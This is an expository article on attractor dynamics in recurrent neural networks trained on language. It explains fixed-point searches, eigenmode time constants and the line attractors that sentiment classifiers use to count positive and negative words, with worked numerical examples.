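# Attractor dynamics in recurrent neural networks trained on language

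## Recurrent networks as dynamical systems

A recurrent neural network (RNN) processes a sequence one element at a time. In text, the elements are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network stores information about the tokens it has processed in a vector of numbers, called the hidden state, and updates that vector by the same rule at every token. This makes it a dynamical system, which is anything with a state and a rule for computing the next state from the present one. The mathematics of such systems describes where a state comes to rest and how fast it gets there. An attractor is a set of states to which nearby states return when the input stops. In networks that classify text, attractors can serve as memory.

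Trained recurrent networks are hard to understand one unit at a time. *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues, 2019) plots the activity of every unit in a network trained to tell positive reviews from negative ones, over the first 150 tokens of a document, and the individual traces look inscrutable. Some units in such networks follow a recognisable feature of the text, but most do not. One can instead treat the whole hidden state as a single point in a space with one dimension per unit, so that reading a document traces a path through that space. The path can be simple even when hundreds of individual traces are jagged. Suppose that each unit's activity is a fixed multiple of a single slowly changing quantity, plus a fluctuation that fades after a word or two. The plots will look tangled,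 even though the state as a whole moves back and forth along a line.

### The update rule and four versions of it

In symbols, the rule is

$$h_t = F(h_{t-1}, x_t),$$

where $h_t$ is the hidden state after token $t$, $x_t$ is the vector that stands for that token, and $F$ is the network's update. Training adjusts the weights inside $F$. Afterwards they stay put, so a given word arriving in a given state always has the same effect. In a different state the same word may act differently, because $F$ is nonlinear.

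A text classifier also needs a readout, a linear map from the last hidden state $h_T$ to one score per class:

$$y = W h_T + b.$$

Each row of the matrix $W$ corresponds to a class and is a direction in the state space. The score of a class rises as the state moves along its row. The component of $h_T$ orthogonal to every row does not affect the classification.

Recurrent architectures differ in $F$. Collins, Sohl-Dickstein and Sussillo (2016), in *Capacity and Trainability in Recurrent Neural Networks*, set out the equations of the four that matter here. The vanilla RNN multiplies the old state and the new input by weight matrices, adds a constant, and passes the result through a simple nonlinear function such as tanh. The update-gate RNN, which Collins and colleagues introduced, adds a single gate, a vector $g_t$ of numbers between 0 and 1 that depends on the old state and the new input:

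$$h_t = g_t \cdot h_{t-1} + (1 - g_t) \cdot c_t.$$

Here $c_t$ is a candidate state, computed the way a vanilla RNN computes its new state, and the dots stand for unit-by-unit multiplication. A unit with an old value of 2, a candidate of −1 and a gate of 0.9 moves to 1.7. A gate of 0 would move it to −1, and a gate of 1 would keep it at 2.

The gated recurrent unit (GRU) has an update gate of the same kind, and a reset gate that scales the old state before it is used to compute the candidate state. The long short-term memory network (LSTM) keeps a second vector, the cell. A forget gate scales the old contents of the cell, an input gate scales what enters it, and an output gate sets how much of the cell passes into the hidden state. An LSTM computes its next step from both the cell and the hidden state, so its state as a dynamical system is the pair.

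### Fixed points and attractors in one variable

Most of the vocabulary of attractors fits into a network with one linear unit:

$$h_t = \lambda h_{t-1} + x_t.$$

Let $x_t$ be +1 for a positive word, −1 for a negative word and 0 for a neutral one, and let the state start at 0. Applying the rule over and over gives

$$h_T = x_T + \lambda x_{T-1} + \lambda^2 x_{T-2} + \dots + \lambda^{T-1} x_1,$$

so a word that came $k$ tokens before the end counts $\lambda^k$ times. Everything depends on $\lambda$.

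A fixed point is a hidden state that the update leaves unchanged for a given constant input, usually zero. With zero input, the fixed points of this network are the solutions of $h = \lambda h$. If $\lambda = 0.5$, the only solution is $h = 0$. A state of 8 goes to 4, then 2, then 1, and every other starting value shrinks towards zero in the same way. Zero is therefore an attractor, and its basin, the set of starting states that lead to it, is the whole number line. If $\lambda = 1.1$, zero is still a fixed point, but it repels other states. A state of 0.01 grows by a tenth at each token and passes 1 after 49 tokens. If $\lambda = 1$, every number is a fixed point, and the state keeps the value it had after the last word.

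For example, a classifier that uses the sign of $h_T$ as its prediction might receive two ten-token documents. Document A starts with two positive words and ends with one negative word, and document B starts with one positive word and ends with two negative words. All other tokens are neutral.

| | True total | $\lambda = 0.5$ | $\lambda = 1$ | $\lambda = 1.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document A | +1 | −0.99 | +1 | +3.50 |
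| Document B | −1 | −1.50 | −1 | +0.26 |

The unit keeps a running total only when $\lambda = 1$. At $\lambda = 0.5$, the opening of document A has almost no effect on the unit's final state, and the verdict is wrong. At $\lambda = 1.1$, the effect of document B's opening word grows until it outweighs two later words.

Training adjusts weights in small steps, and nothing in particular makes it stop at exactly $\lambda = 1$. At $\lambda = 0.99$ zero is again the only true fixed point, but a state of 1 moves by just 0.01 per token. A state that the update changes very little is called a slow point. Whether a point is slow enough depends on the length of the text. The Yelp reviews that Maheswaranathan and colleagues used average about 175 words. Over that length, a word keeps 17% of its weight at $\lambda = 0.99$ and 84% at $\lambda = 0.999$. Aitken, Ramasesh and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry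 of integration in text classification RNNs*, use the same criterion and define a fixed point as a state that is approximately fixed over the length of an average phrase in the task. Much of the literature uses "fixed point" where "slow point" would be more exact.

With one unit, the line of fixed points at $\lambda = 1$ fills the entire space, so there are no states outside it to attract. If we add a second unit whose value halves at every token, a state of (3, 8) goes to (3, 4), then (3, 2), and ends up close to (3, 0). The horizontal axis is now a line attractor, a one-dimensional curve of fixed or slow points that attracts states from the side without changing their position along it. That position can store one continuous quantity, here the number 3. In a network with hundreds of units, the line may run in a direction that involves all of them, in which case the stored number is spread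 across every unit.

### The network at rest and the network reading

When a network reads text, its input changes with each word, so its state usually keeps moving until the text ends. The fixed points also depend on the input. At $\lambda = 0.5$, for example, a constant input of 1 moves the fixed point from 0 to 2. One must therefore distinguish the network driven by text, $h_t = F(h_{t-1}, x_t)$, from the autonomous network, $h_t = F(h_{t-1}, 0)$, whose input is always zero. Nearly all the fixed points in the work on text classifiers belong to the autonomous network.

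Studying a recurrent network without input helps explain how it processes text, because each word pushes the state and the autonomous dynamics largely determine what happens to that push afterwards. This approximation is good only if the driven state stays near the resting states. To test this, Maheswaranathan and colleagues started networks from states picked at random among those that occur on test reviews, cut off the input, and measured how far the state moved per step relative to its size. The movement fell to nearly zero within a few steps, and often it was small to begin with. They also found that the average word vector lies very close to the zero vector, so zero input is close to the average input these networks receive. Both checks concern sentiment classifiers, and a network whose state moves far from its resting states with each token would need a different analysis.

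Researchers use principal component analysis (PCA) to study hidden states with hundreds of dimensions. PCA finds the direction along which the hidden states from many documents vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the first, and so on. It also calculates the share of the total variance that each direction accounts for. If a hundred units always rise and fall in fixed proportion, one direction accounts for all the variance, but if they vary independently and by similar amounts, about a hundred directions are needed. In an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews, Maheswaranathan and colleagues found that two or three directions accounted for about 90% of the variance, whereas the states of untrained networks spread over many more.

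Limited capacity does not explain why the hidden states occupy so few dimensions. Collins and colleagues estimated, from tests in which a network had to remember a single input vector, that recurrent networks can store roughly one real number per hidden unit. However, PCA shows only where the states lie, not how they move. A long, thin cloud of states may surround a line attractor, or it may result from inputs that push the state along one direction and whose effects fade at once. A direction with little variance may also strongly affect the output if the readout gives it a large weight.

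### One verdict or a prediction at every word

A classifier produces one answer per document, which the readout computes from the final hidden state $h_T$ alone. Training penalises only mistakes in that answer, so the network can discard anything that does not affect the final scores. For sentiment, a running total of positive and negative words provides much of the information needed.

A language model, in the sense used here, predicts the next word after every word. Its readout uses each $h_t$ to score every word in the vocabulary, so the training loss depends on the state at every position. A running total is not enough for this task because addition ignores order. It would leave the state the same after "dog chases" as after "chases dog", although different words are likely to follow. The state has to carry some information that helps predict only the next word and some that stays useful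 for a page. A line attractor in a sentiment classifier is therefore no evidence that a language model has one, even if the two share an architecture.

### From word classes to line attractors

Both kinds of training go back to about 1990. In *Finding Structure in Time*, Elman (1990) trained a small recurrent network with 150 hidden units to predict the next word in a stream of 10,000 artificial sentences. Each sentence was two or three words long, and the vocabulary had 29 words. The code for each word was arbitrary and carried no information about its meaning or part of speech. After training, Elman averaged the hidden states that followed each word and grouped the averages by similarity. Nouns separated from verbs, animate nouns from inanimate ones, and humans from animals. When he replaced "man" with an unknown word, "zog", the average state for "zog" fell where the average for "man"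 had been, with no further training. Elman notes in a footnote that words of one class follow similar words, so their averages could resemble one another even in a network that had learned nothing. The grouping therefore needs to be checked on single occurrences.

Elman's diagram shows where a network's states lie, while Pollack studied how tokens move the network from one state to another, in *Language Induction by Phase Transition in Dynamical Recognizers* (1990) and at greater length in *The Induction of Dynamical Recognizers* (1991). He trained networks as classifiers, with an error signal only at the end of each string, and contrasted this with the "predictive" training of Elman and others. In his scheme, each token is a transformation of the state space, and a decision function classifies the string from the final state. For example, a single number is enough to check whether brackets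 balance. Start at 1, halve the number at each opening bracket, double it at each closing one, and accept the string if the result exceeds 0.75. Three open brackets leave the state at 1/8. An extra closing bracket would bring the state to 2, which the rule resets to 0, and the state then stays at 0 because halving or doubling 0 gives 0.

Pollack also showed that attractors can determine whether a network generalises. He trained a small network to accept strings with an odd number of 1s, using examples of at most five digits, and then tested it on long runs of 1s, where the correct answer alternates with each digit. After 84 passes through the training data, the network's response still settled on a single value as the runs grew longer. This was a point attractor, so the network could not tell long odd strings from long even ones. One pass later, a small change in the weights had turned the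 point into a periodic attractor, a cycle between two values. With more training, the two values moved far enough apart for a threshold to separate them. The constant input here is 1 rather than zero, which is why the definition of a fixed point has to specify the input.

The line attractor came from neuroscience. The eyes can hold any horizontal position, so the brain must store a continuous quantity, and steady activity in neurons of the brainstem and cerebellum appears to represent it. Seung (1996), in *How the brain keeps the eyes still*, reinterpreted existing recordings as evidence that this activity forms an attractive line of fixed points. *Optogenetic perturbations reveal the dynamics of an oculomotor integrator* describes a later network model whose state is a pair of numbers, the activity of a left and of a right population of neurons. The stable states lie along a line, and each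 point on it corresponds to an eye position. At one end the left population is strongly active and the right is nearly silent, and at the other end this is reversed. Seung pointed out that such a line depends on precisely tuned positive feedback. In the one-variable network, this means $\lambda$ must be very close to 1.

Seung's line attractor was a hypothesis about a brain. In *Opening the black box* (2013), David Sussillo and Omri Barak proposed a way to look for such structures in a trained artificial network, where every weight can be inspected. *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems* (Smith, Linderman and Sussillo, 2021) describes the method as finding the network's fixed and slow points by numerical optimisation, replacing the update near each point with a linear approximation, and studying the linear system instead. Smith and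 colleagues add that the method has worked in many applications but is not guaranteed to work on a given network. Sussillo and Barak tried it on vanilla RNNs with simple tasks, and six years later Maheswaranathan and colleagues applied it to networks trained on real reviews.

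## Finding fixed points and separating slow modes

A text classifier has hundreds of nonlinear units, so researchers have to search for its fixed points numerically instead of solving for them by hand. Maheswaranathan and colleagues used the following procedure on sentiment classifiers.

1. Run the trained network on many documents and save the hidden states that it passes through.
2. Draw a random sample of these states. Starting from each one, change the state $h$, leaving the weights alone, so as to make $q(h) = \frac{1}{N}\lVert h - F(h,0)\rVert^2$ as small as possible. Here $N$ is the number of units.
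3. Keep the states at which $q$ ends up below a threshold. Maheswaranathan and colleagues set it at $10^{-8}$ and found about 500 points for each architecture.
4. At each of these points, compute the recurrent Jacobian $J$ and the input Jacobian $J_{\text{inp}}$, two matrices of derivatives that give the local linear rule.
5. Split $J$ into eigenvectors and eigenvalues, $J = R \Lambda L$, and convert each eigenvalue into a time constant.
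6. For any word of interest, calculate how strongly it drives each mode, that is, each eigenvector direction with its eigenvalue.

### What the search finds

The quantity $q$ is the squared distance that the state would move in one step without input, divided by the number of units. It is zero at a fixed point and positive everywhere else. Sussillo and Barak, who devised the search, compare $q$ to kinetic energy. They worked with continuous-time networks, where $F$ gives the velocity of the state. In a network that reads tokens, the step $F(h,0) - h$ takes the place of the velocity.

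Running the network without input until it stops finds attractors, and running the dynamics backwards finds points that repel in every direction. Neither finds saddle points, which attract states along some directions and repel them along others. Sussillo and Barak showed why saddles matter with a 1,000-unit network that stored three binary values. They started the search from 600 states and found 26 distinct fixed points. Eight were attractors, one for each combination of the three values, and most of the others were saddles with a single unstable direction. When an input pulse was too weak to flip a value, the state moved towards a saddle and then returned to its original attractor. Stronger pulses brought it closer to the saddle, and eventually it crossed to the other attractor.

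Running a network without input for a long time misses most of a line or sheet of slow points, because the state drifts along it towards the few points that are exactly fixed. Sussillo and Barak trained a 100-unit network to output the average of the last two numbers it had received. Their search found a two-dimensional sheet of slow points, only two of which were true fixed points. Without input, the state drifted slowly along the sheet in simulations of 1,000 seconds. An ordinary trial took only about 30 seconds, so the whole sheet was effectively fixed during a trial.

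The minimisation can also stop at a place where $q$ is not zero. The gradient of $q$ is

$$\nabla q = \frac{2}{N}\,(I - J)^{\top}\,\bigl(h - F(h,0)\bigr),$$

which vanishes at every fixed point. It also vanishes if the remaining step, $h - F(h,0)$, is a left eigenvector of $J$ with eigenvalue 1. Sussillo and Barak report that the continuous-time version of this condition accounts for most local minima in recurrent networks. Some of these minima are what they call ghosts, places where a fixed point would exist if the parameters were slightly different. Their example is

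$$\dot{x}_1 = x_2 - (x_1^2 + \tfrac14 + a), \qquad \dot{x}_2 = x_1 - x_2.$$

For negative $a$, this system has two fixed points. They merge at $a = 0$ and disappear when $a$ is positive, but $q$ still has a minimum where they met. At $a = 0.01$, each variable changes by only 0.005 per unit of time at that minimum. Nearby paths converge on this region, called a ghost, and slow down in it. A ghost is one kind of slow point if the state drifts through it slowly enough.

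### From the update rule to separate modes

Entry $(i, j)$ of the recurrent Jacobian is the change in unit $i$'s new value per small change in unit $j$'s old value. The input Jacobian gives the same information for each component of the word vector. For a fixed point $h^*$ and zero input, the first-order Taylor expansion of the update is

$$h_t \approx F(h^*, 0) + J\,(h_{t-1} - h^*) + J_{\text{inp}}\,x_t.$$

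Because $F(h^*,0) \approx h^*$, the displacement $\Delta h_t = h_t - h^*$ follows the linear rule

$$\Delta h_t = J\,\Delta h_{t-1} + J_{\text{inp}}\,x_t.$$

A word first displaces the state by $J_{\text{inp}}x$, and each later token multiplies that displacement by $J$, so after $k$ more tokens the word's contribution is $J^k J_{\text{inp}} x$. In this approximation words do not interact, so the final state is the sum of their contributions.

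The eigendecomposition makes the power $J^k$ easy to read. The columns of $R$ are the right eigenvectors $r_a$, the rows of $L = R^{-1}$ are the left eigenvectors $\ell_a^{\top}$, and the diagonal matrix $\Lambda$ holds the eigenvalues $\lambda_a$. Since $LR$ is the identity, $J^2 = R\Lambda L R \Lambda L = R\Lambda^2 L$, and likewise $J^k = R\Lambda^k L$. The effect of one word $k$ tokens later is therefore

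$$J^k J_{\text{inp}}\,x = \sum_{a=1}^{N} \lambda_a^k \; r_a \; \bigl(\ell_a^{\top} J_{\text{inp}}\,x\bigr).$$

The bracket is a single number that measures how much the word contributes to mode $a$. The factor $\lambda_a^k$ is the fraction of that contribution that remains after $k$ steps, and $r_a$ is the mode's direction in state space. The modes do not mix, so each behaves like the one-variable network of the previous section.

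To turn an eigenvalue into a memory span in tokens, one equates $|\lambda|^k$ with the exponential $e^{-k/\tau}$ and solves for the time constant:

$$\tau = \left|\frac{1}{\ln|\lambda|}\right|.$$

After $\tau$ tokens, a decaying mode retains $1/e$ of its activity, or about 37%. The time constant is 1.4 tokens for $\lambda = 0.5$, 99.5 for $\lambda = 0.99$, and 999.5 for $\lambda = 0.999$. Very long time constants are hard to estimate precisely because a small change in an eigenvalue near 1 changes the time constant so much. The outer absolute value signs make the time constant positive for both decaying and growing modes, so one has to check whether $|\lambda|$ is below or above 1 to tell them apart. For example, an eigenvalue of 1.01 gives a time constant of 100.5 tokens, but activity in that mode grows by a factor of $e$ over that time. Eigenvalues can also come in complex pairs, which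 make the state rotate as it decays or grows.

### Why a mode has two eigenvectors

The right eigenvector sets where a mode stores information, while the left eigenvector selects which part of a word the mode stores. The two can point in quite different directions. Consider a network with two units, a fixed point at the origin and the recurrent Jacobian

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 0.99 & 0.5 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

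At each token, the first unit's new value is 99% of its old value plus half of the second unit's old value, and the second unit's value halves. The eigenvalues are 0.99 and 0.5, with time constants of about 99.5 and 1.4 tokens. The slow right eigenvector is $r_1 = (1, 0)$, because activity in the first unit alone stays there and shrinks by 1% per token. The fast right eigenvector is $r_2 = (1, -0.98)$. Inverting the matrix whose columns are $r_1$ and $r_2$ gives the left eigenvectors as rows, $\ell_1 = (1, 1.02)$ for the slow mode and $\ell_2 = (0, -1.02)$ for the fast one.

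Suppose three different words produce the immediate displacements $J_{\text{inp}}x$ in the top row of this table. The rows below show what remains of each displacement.

| Tokens later | Word A | Word B | Word C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, −0.98) |
| 1 | (0.500, 0.500) | (0.990, 0) | (0.500, −0.490) |
| 2 | (0.745, 0.250) | (0.980, 0) | (0.250, −0.245) |
| 10 | (0.922, 0.001) | (0.904, 0) | (0.001, −0.001) |
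| 100 | (0.374, 0.000) | (0.366, 0) | (0.000, 0.000) |

Word A acts only on the second unit, at right angles to the storage direction, but its effect lasts because the second unit passes its activity on to the first. After ten tokens, nearly all of the displacement lies along $(1, 0)$. This follows from the left eigenvector $\ell_1$, whose product with $(0, 1)$ is 1.02. Word A therefore leaves slightly more in the slow mode than word B, which acts along the storage direction and has a product of 1. Word C displaces the first unit as much as word B does, but its effect soon decays because its displacement is orthogonal to $\ell_1$.

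Training does nothing to make a recurrent network's Jacobian $J$ symmetric, so the left and right eigenvectors of a mode can point in different directions, and the immediate push along the storage direction may not show what the network keeps. Finding out whether the network remembers a word therefore requires computing $\ell_1^{\top}J_{\text{inp}}x$, which Maheswaranathan and colleagues call the input projection. They also scale $r_1$ to unit length, because doubling $r_1$ and halving $\ell_1$ leaves $J$ unchanged, and the size of the projection would otherwise be meaningless. *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (Maheswaranathan and Sussillo, 2020) used left eigenvectors to find which modes a word such as "not" excites in a small artificial language.

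We can consider the slowest mode alone only after the other modes have decayed. If we change the second unit's own eigenvalue from 0.5 to 0.98, the time constants become 99.5 and 49.5 tokens, and $\ell_1$ becomes $(1, 50)$. An input of $(0, 1)$ then contributes 50 to the first unit through the slow mode and −50 through the other, so the two almost cancel at first. After ten tokens the first unit is at 4.4, whereas the slow mode alone would give 45. When two modes have similar eigenvalues and nearly parallel eigenvectors, we have to add their effects before interpreting them.

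### Choosing the input and the starting states

The search for fixed points replaces the text with a constant input, usually zero. Slow modes magnify small errors in this choice. In the one-variable network, a constant input $m$ moves the fixed point to $m/(1-\lambda)$, so an average input of 0.01 would shift it by 1 at $\lambda = 0.99$ and by 10 at $\lambda = 0.999$. The average word vector in the networks that Maheswaranathan and colleagues studied lies within 0.008 of zero, but this alone doesn't show that zero is accurate enough. Better evidence is that they obtained the same results when they linearized around the average word vector instead of zero.

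If a network receives a constant input throughout its task, the search for fixed points should include that input rather than set it to zero. Sussillo and Barak trained a 200-unit network to produce sine waves at 51 frequencies, with a steady input that set the frequency. When they included that input in the search, they found a suitable fixed point for each frequency, and none of these points existed without the input.

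Starting from visited states keeps the search in the part of the space that the network uses. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo started from 10,000 states that a network had passed through while classifying reviews. Such a search can miss fixed points that the network rarely approaches, including saddles between two attractors, so failure to find one is weak evidence that none exists. The method also builds in some agreement between the fixed points and the visited states. If the visited states form a long, thin cloud and each starting state has to move only a little to become slow enough, the points that the search returns will form a similar cloud. The density of these points along a line reflects how often the network visits each part of it and does not measure the forces there.

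### How slow is slow enough

Whether a threshold on $q$ is strict enough depends on the network. With $q < 10^{-8}$ and 100 units, the state can move by up to 0.001 per token, or 0.175 over a 175-word review if it keeps moving in the same direction. That drift is negligible if the attractor is much longer than 0.175, but not if their lengths are similar.

The formula for $q$ also varies. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo, like Google's *Source code for renn.rnn.fixed_points* (2020), use half the squared distance without dividing by the number of units. For a 100-unit network, this makes $q$ 50 times larger than the mean squared distance at the same state. A threshold of $10^{-8}$ is then 50 times stricter, so two studies that report the same threshold may have accepted very different points.

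A loose threshold can also make a single fixed point look like a line. For example, suppose a 100-unit network has one fixed point and one slow mode, with $\lambda = 0.999$. A state at distance $d$ from the fixed point along that mode would move by $0.001d$ per token, so every state along the mode within a distance of 1 would pass the $10^{-8}$ test. At $10^{-10}$, the apparent line would shrink to a tenth of that length. The network would still have a usable memory along this mode, but the length of the line in a plot would depend mainly on the researcher's threshold. Maheswaranathan and colleagues report similar results with other thresholds, which counts against this explanation in their networks.

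Comparing the terms of the Taylor expansion can show where the linear approximation holds, without relying on a fixed cutoff. Around a slow point that is not quite fixed, the linear rule includes a constant drift. Sussillo and Barak require the linear term to be larger than both this drift and the quadratic term. The approximation then holds in a shell around the slow point, far enough out that the linear term exceeds the drift and close enough in that the quadratic term is small. In practice, they found the drift negligible.

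Maheswaranathan and Sussillo use a related rule, that the drift must be much smaller than $J\,\Delta h$. Along a slow mode, this is a much weaker requirement than Sussillo and Barak's, whose linear term is a velocity and corresponds to $(J - I)\,\Delta h$ in a network that reads tokens. For example, for a displacement of 0.5 along a mode with $\lambda = 0.999$, $J\,\Delta h$ has a length of almost 0.5, but the displacement shrinks by only 0.0005 per token. A drift of 0.001 per token easily passes the weaker test, even though it moves the state twice as fast as the decay does. The linear rule still predicts the next state well, but the time constant alone would poorly describe the movement over a hundred tokens.

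Smith and colleagues point out that even a good set of slow points doesn't come with a rule for which one to use for a given state, and that the standard remedy is to use the nearest. But the state may not return to the nearest point. If we raise the slow eigenvalue in the two-unit example to exactly 1, every point on the horizontal axis is fixed. The nearest to $(0, 1)$ is $(0, 0)$, but without further input the state moves to $(1, 0)$. Choosing the wrong point adds to the error of the linear approximation, and this error builds up over many steps.

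### What the Hartman–Grobman theorem leaves out

The usual mathematical justification for linearizing around a fixed point is the Hartman–Grobman theorem. It applies to hyperbolic fixed points, which in a network that updates in steps are those where no eigenvalue has an absolute value of exactly 1. Near such a point, the nonlinear system behaves qualitatively like its linear approximation. An ideal line attractor has an eigenvalue of exactly 1 at every point along it, so its fixed points are not hyperbolic and the theorem does not apply. Smith and colleagues mention this gap but say it has not seemed to cause major problems in practice.

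Two one-variable systems show what can go wrong:

$$h_t = h_{t-1} - h_{t-1}^3 \qquad \text{and} \qquad h_t = h_{t-1} + h_{t-1}^3.$$

The systems $h_t = h_{t-1} - h_{t-1}^3$ and $h_t = h_{t-1} + h_{t-1}^3$ both have a fixed point at zero with an eigenvalue of 1. They also have the same linear approximation, $h_t = h_{t-1}$, which keeps the state unchanged forever. But a state that starts at 0.1 loses half its value in about 150 tokens in the first system and passes 0.5 after about 50 tokens in the second. The linear terms cancel exactly in the change $h_t - h_{t-1}$, so the cubic term determines whether the state shrinks or grows.

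An eigenvalue of 0.999 would satisfy the theorem, but the theorem guarantees only that the approximation is qualitatively right in some neighbourhood of the fixed point, and near a slow mode that neighbourhood may be tiny. For example, zero is a stable fixed point of $h_t = 0.999\,h_{t-1} + h_{t-1}^3$, but states decay towards it only if they start within about 0.032 of it, and states farther away grow. The theorem also does not cover slow points that are not exactly fixed.

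The theorem also does not guarantee that the linear rule matches the network's speed. Under the theorem, $h_t = 0.5\,h_{t-1}$ and $h_t = 0.99\,h_{t-1}$ are qualitatively similar because both shrink steadily to zero, but their time constants are 1.4 and 99.5 tokens, and this difference is what matters in a study of memory. Justifying the method therefore requires comparing the linear rule with the trained network. Sussillo and Barak calculated both terms of the expansion in their sine-wave network and found that the linear term was at least twice as large as the quadratic term for all 51 trajectories. Maheswaranathan and colleagues compared the next state under the linear rule with the network's actual next state.

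*Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) keeps some of the nonlinear terms by using spectral submanifolds, which are curved, low-dimensional surfaces that extend from a steady state and attract nearby states. An explicit polynomial describes the slow movement on such a surface, so a cubic term like the one above would remain in the model. The theory has its own conditions on the eigenvalues at the steady state.

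### Software and a different kind of search

In 2018, Matthew Golub and David Sussillo published FixedPointFinder, a free toolbox that finds fixed points and computes the linear dynamics around them. They wrote it for the neural network library TensorFlow. Its README now also mentions PyTorch, another such library, and the code last changed in July 2024, according to ecosyste.ms' *FixedPointFinder*.

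Other packages offer similar searches, and their settings matter as much as the threshold. The toolbox canns uses half the squared distance with a default threshold of $10^{-8}$. The package rnntoolkit can continue the search from points whose $q$ is far above the median, and discard points that end up far from all the starting states. Google's code can remove points with no close neighbour, which makes a plot of a line attractor cleaner but may also delete real structure. When Sussillo and Barak added random noise to the weights of their averaging network, the sheet of slow points stayed in roughly the same place, but the search also found a fixed point detached from the sheet, which a filter for isolated points could have removed.

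*Identifying Fixed Points in Recurrent Neural Networks using Directional Fibers* (Katz and Reggia, 2016) describes a search that does not depend on states the network has visited. It applies to vanilla networks with the update $\tanh(Wv)$, where $v$ is the state and $W$ the weight matrix. For a chosen direction $c$, the search considers all the states from which the next step, $\tanh(Wv) - v$, would be parallel to $c$. Under suitable conditions these states form curves, together called a directional fibre. Every fixed point lies on the fibre, since a step of length zero counts as parallel to any direction. The algorithm follows the fibre in small increments and records where the step length reaches zero. If $W$ is invertible, one can calculate an increment small enough to guarantee that the algorithm follows the fibre correctly.

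On one 64-unit network, the fibre search found 694 fixed points that an existing minimisation method missed, but it missed 476 that the minimisation found, so combining the two gives better coverage than using either alone. The fibre search has a drawback for approximate line attractors, because Katz and Reggia count a state as fixed only if its remaining movement is within the computer's rounding error. This standard would exclude most of the slow points in which a text classifier may store its running total.

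## Sentiment as a position along a line

Maheswaranathan and colleagues used this method to find out how a recurrent network classifies text as positive or negative. They trained LSTMs, GRUs, update-gate RNNs and vanilla RNNs on each of three datasets: 500,000 user reviews from Yelp, 50,000 strongly positive or strongly negative film reviews from IMDB, and 11,855 sentences from film reviews in the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. For each combination of architecture and dataset, they analysed the network that did best on validation data.

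The main example is the LSTM trained on Yelp reviews, whose hidden states vary mostly along two or three principal components. In a plot of the first two, the state started near the middle and moved in small steps towards one end of a line during a positive review and towards the other end during a negative one. Words such as "amazing" and "great" moved it one way, "bad" and "horrible" moved it the other, and neutral words barely moved it.

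Maheswaranathan and colleagues suspected that the network had a line attractor and worked out what else should be true if it did. Its slow points should form a curve that runs in the direction of the readout. Each slow point should attract nearby states and then hold them almost still. Near every slow point, positive and negative words should push the state in clearly different directions, and the recurrent dynamics should turn those pushes into movement along the curve.

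### The line and its time constants

The search found about 500 slow points. Maheswaranathan and colleagues projected them onto principal components fitted to the hidden states rather than to the slow points. These axes still captured a very high share of the slow points' variance, which suggests that the hidden states stay close to the slow points as the network processes text. In the projection, the slow points lie along a curve whose main direction matches the readout.

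A flat projection can make scattered points look like a curve. To check for this, they applied locally linear embedding, a method for finding a curve or surface in the full space by preserving how each point relates to its neighbours. It gave every slow point a coordinate between −1 and 1, and these coordinates agreed well with the points' positions along the curve in the projection.

With two classes, the network needs only one score, which is positive for a positive review and negative for a negative one. The curve runs along the readout, so movement along it changes that score.

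At each slow point, nearly all modes were stable, and only a few had eigenvalues close to 1. The slowest mode had a time constant of about 1,000 tokens, though this varied along the line from hundreds to thousands. The next two had time constants of about 100 tokens, and the rest decayed faster. These time constants correspond to eigenvalues of about 0.999 and 0.99. Over an average Yelp review of 175 words, the first word's contribution therefore falls to about 84% of its initial size in the slowest mode and 17% in each of the next two.

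A word from the middle of the review keeps 92% of its contribution in the 1,000-token mode and 42% in a 100-token mode. A mode with a time constant of 5 tokens would keep less than a trillionth of the first word's contribution. Only the slowest mode can therefore give the opening of a review almost as much weight as its end. Maheswaranathan and colleagues focused on this mode but expected several modes to contribute to the network's performance. The two 100-token modes, for example, could carry a good deal of information from the second half of a review, since they keep at least 42% of the contribution of each word there.

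### How words move the state

To test the effect of individual words, Maheswaranathan and colleagues needed lists of positive, negative and neutral words that did not come from the recurrent network. They took them from a bag-of-words classifier, which ignores word order and adds up a fixed weight for each word in a document. Words with large positive or negative weights are themselves evidence of sentiment and are called valence words, while words with weights near zero are neutral.

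For each word $x$, they calculated the immediate push $J_{\text{inp}}x$ and the input projection $\ell_1^{\top}J_{\text{inp}}x$, where $\ell_1$ is the left eigenvector of the slowest mode. Positive and negative words pushed the state in opposite directions, and neutral words pushed it much less. Averaged over 100 words of each kind, the input projections had opposite signs for positive and negative words and were close to zero for neutral ones.

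This pattern held at slow points all along the line. That matters because, in a running total, "great" must count in favour of a review whether the review so far has been good or bad. If positive words had an effect only near the middle of the line, the network would be doing something else, such as letting the first strong opinion determine the result. The averages could still hide exceptions, because a few words with the wrong sign would hardly change an average over a hundred words.

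At nearly every slow point, the slowest mode's right eigenvector $r_1$ overlapped strongly with the main direction of the line. For comparison, Maheswaranathan and colleagues calculated the overlap for random directions, which is usually very small in a high-dimensional space (about 0.06 with 256 units).

These parts fit together in a short formula. If $w$ is the readout vector, a word that came $k$ tokens before the end changes the final score, through the slowest mode, by about

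$$\lambda_1^k \,\bigl(w^{\top} r_1\bigr)\,\bigl(\ell_1^{\top} J_{\text{inp}}\,x\bigr).$$

The last bracket depends on the word, and the first bracket converts movement along the line into score. If $\lambda_1$ is close to 1 and the brackets change little along the line, each word has a fixed weight and the score is the sum of these weights, as in a bag-of-words classifier. Maheswaranathan and colleagues therefore describe the network as mainly counting positive and negative words.

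### A short review, word by word

Suppose a review starts with "Great food. Friendly staff. The wait was awful." The reviewer then writes 166 neutral words about the menu and ends with "mediocre", the 175th word. The table shows the running total in two modes with different time constants. The input projections are invented and, for simplicity, the same for both modes.

| Words | Input projection | Total in a 1,000-token mode | Total in a 100-token mode |
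|---|---|---|---|
| great | +1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| food | 0 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| friendly | +0.6 | 1.60 | 1.58 |
| staff, the, wait, was | 0 | 1.59 | 1.52 |
| awful | −1.2 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| 166 neutral words | 0 | 0.33 | 0.06 |
| mediocre | −0.2 | 0.13 | −0.14 |

The projections add up to +0.2, so a perfect count would make the review mildly positive. The two modes nearly agree after the first eight words, then diverge during the menu passage. The 100-token mode loses most of its total while the network processes these neutral words, so a single weak complaint at the end turns it negative. The 1,000-token mode correctly ends positive, by some margin.

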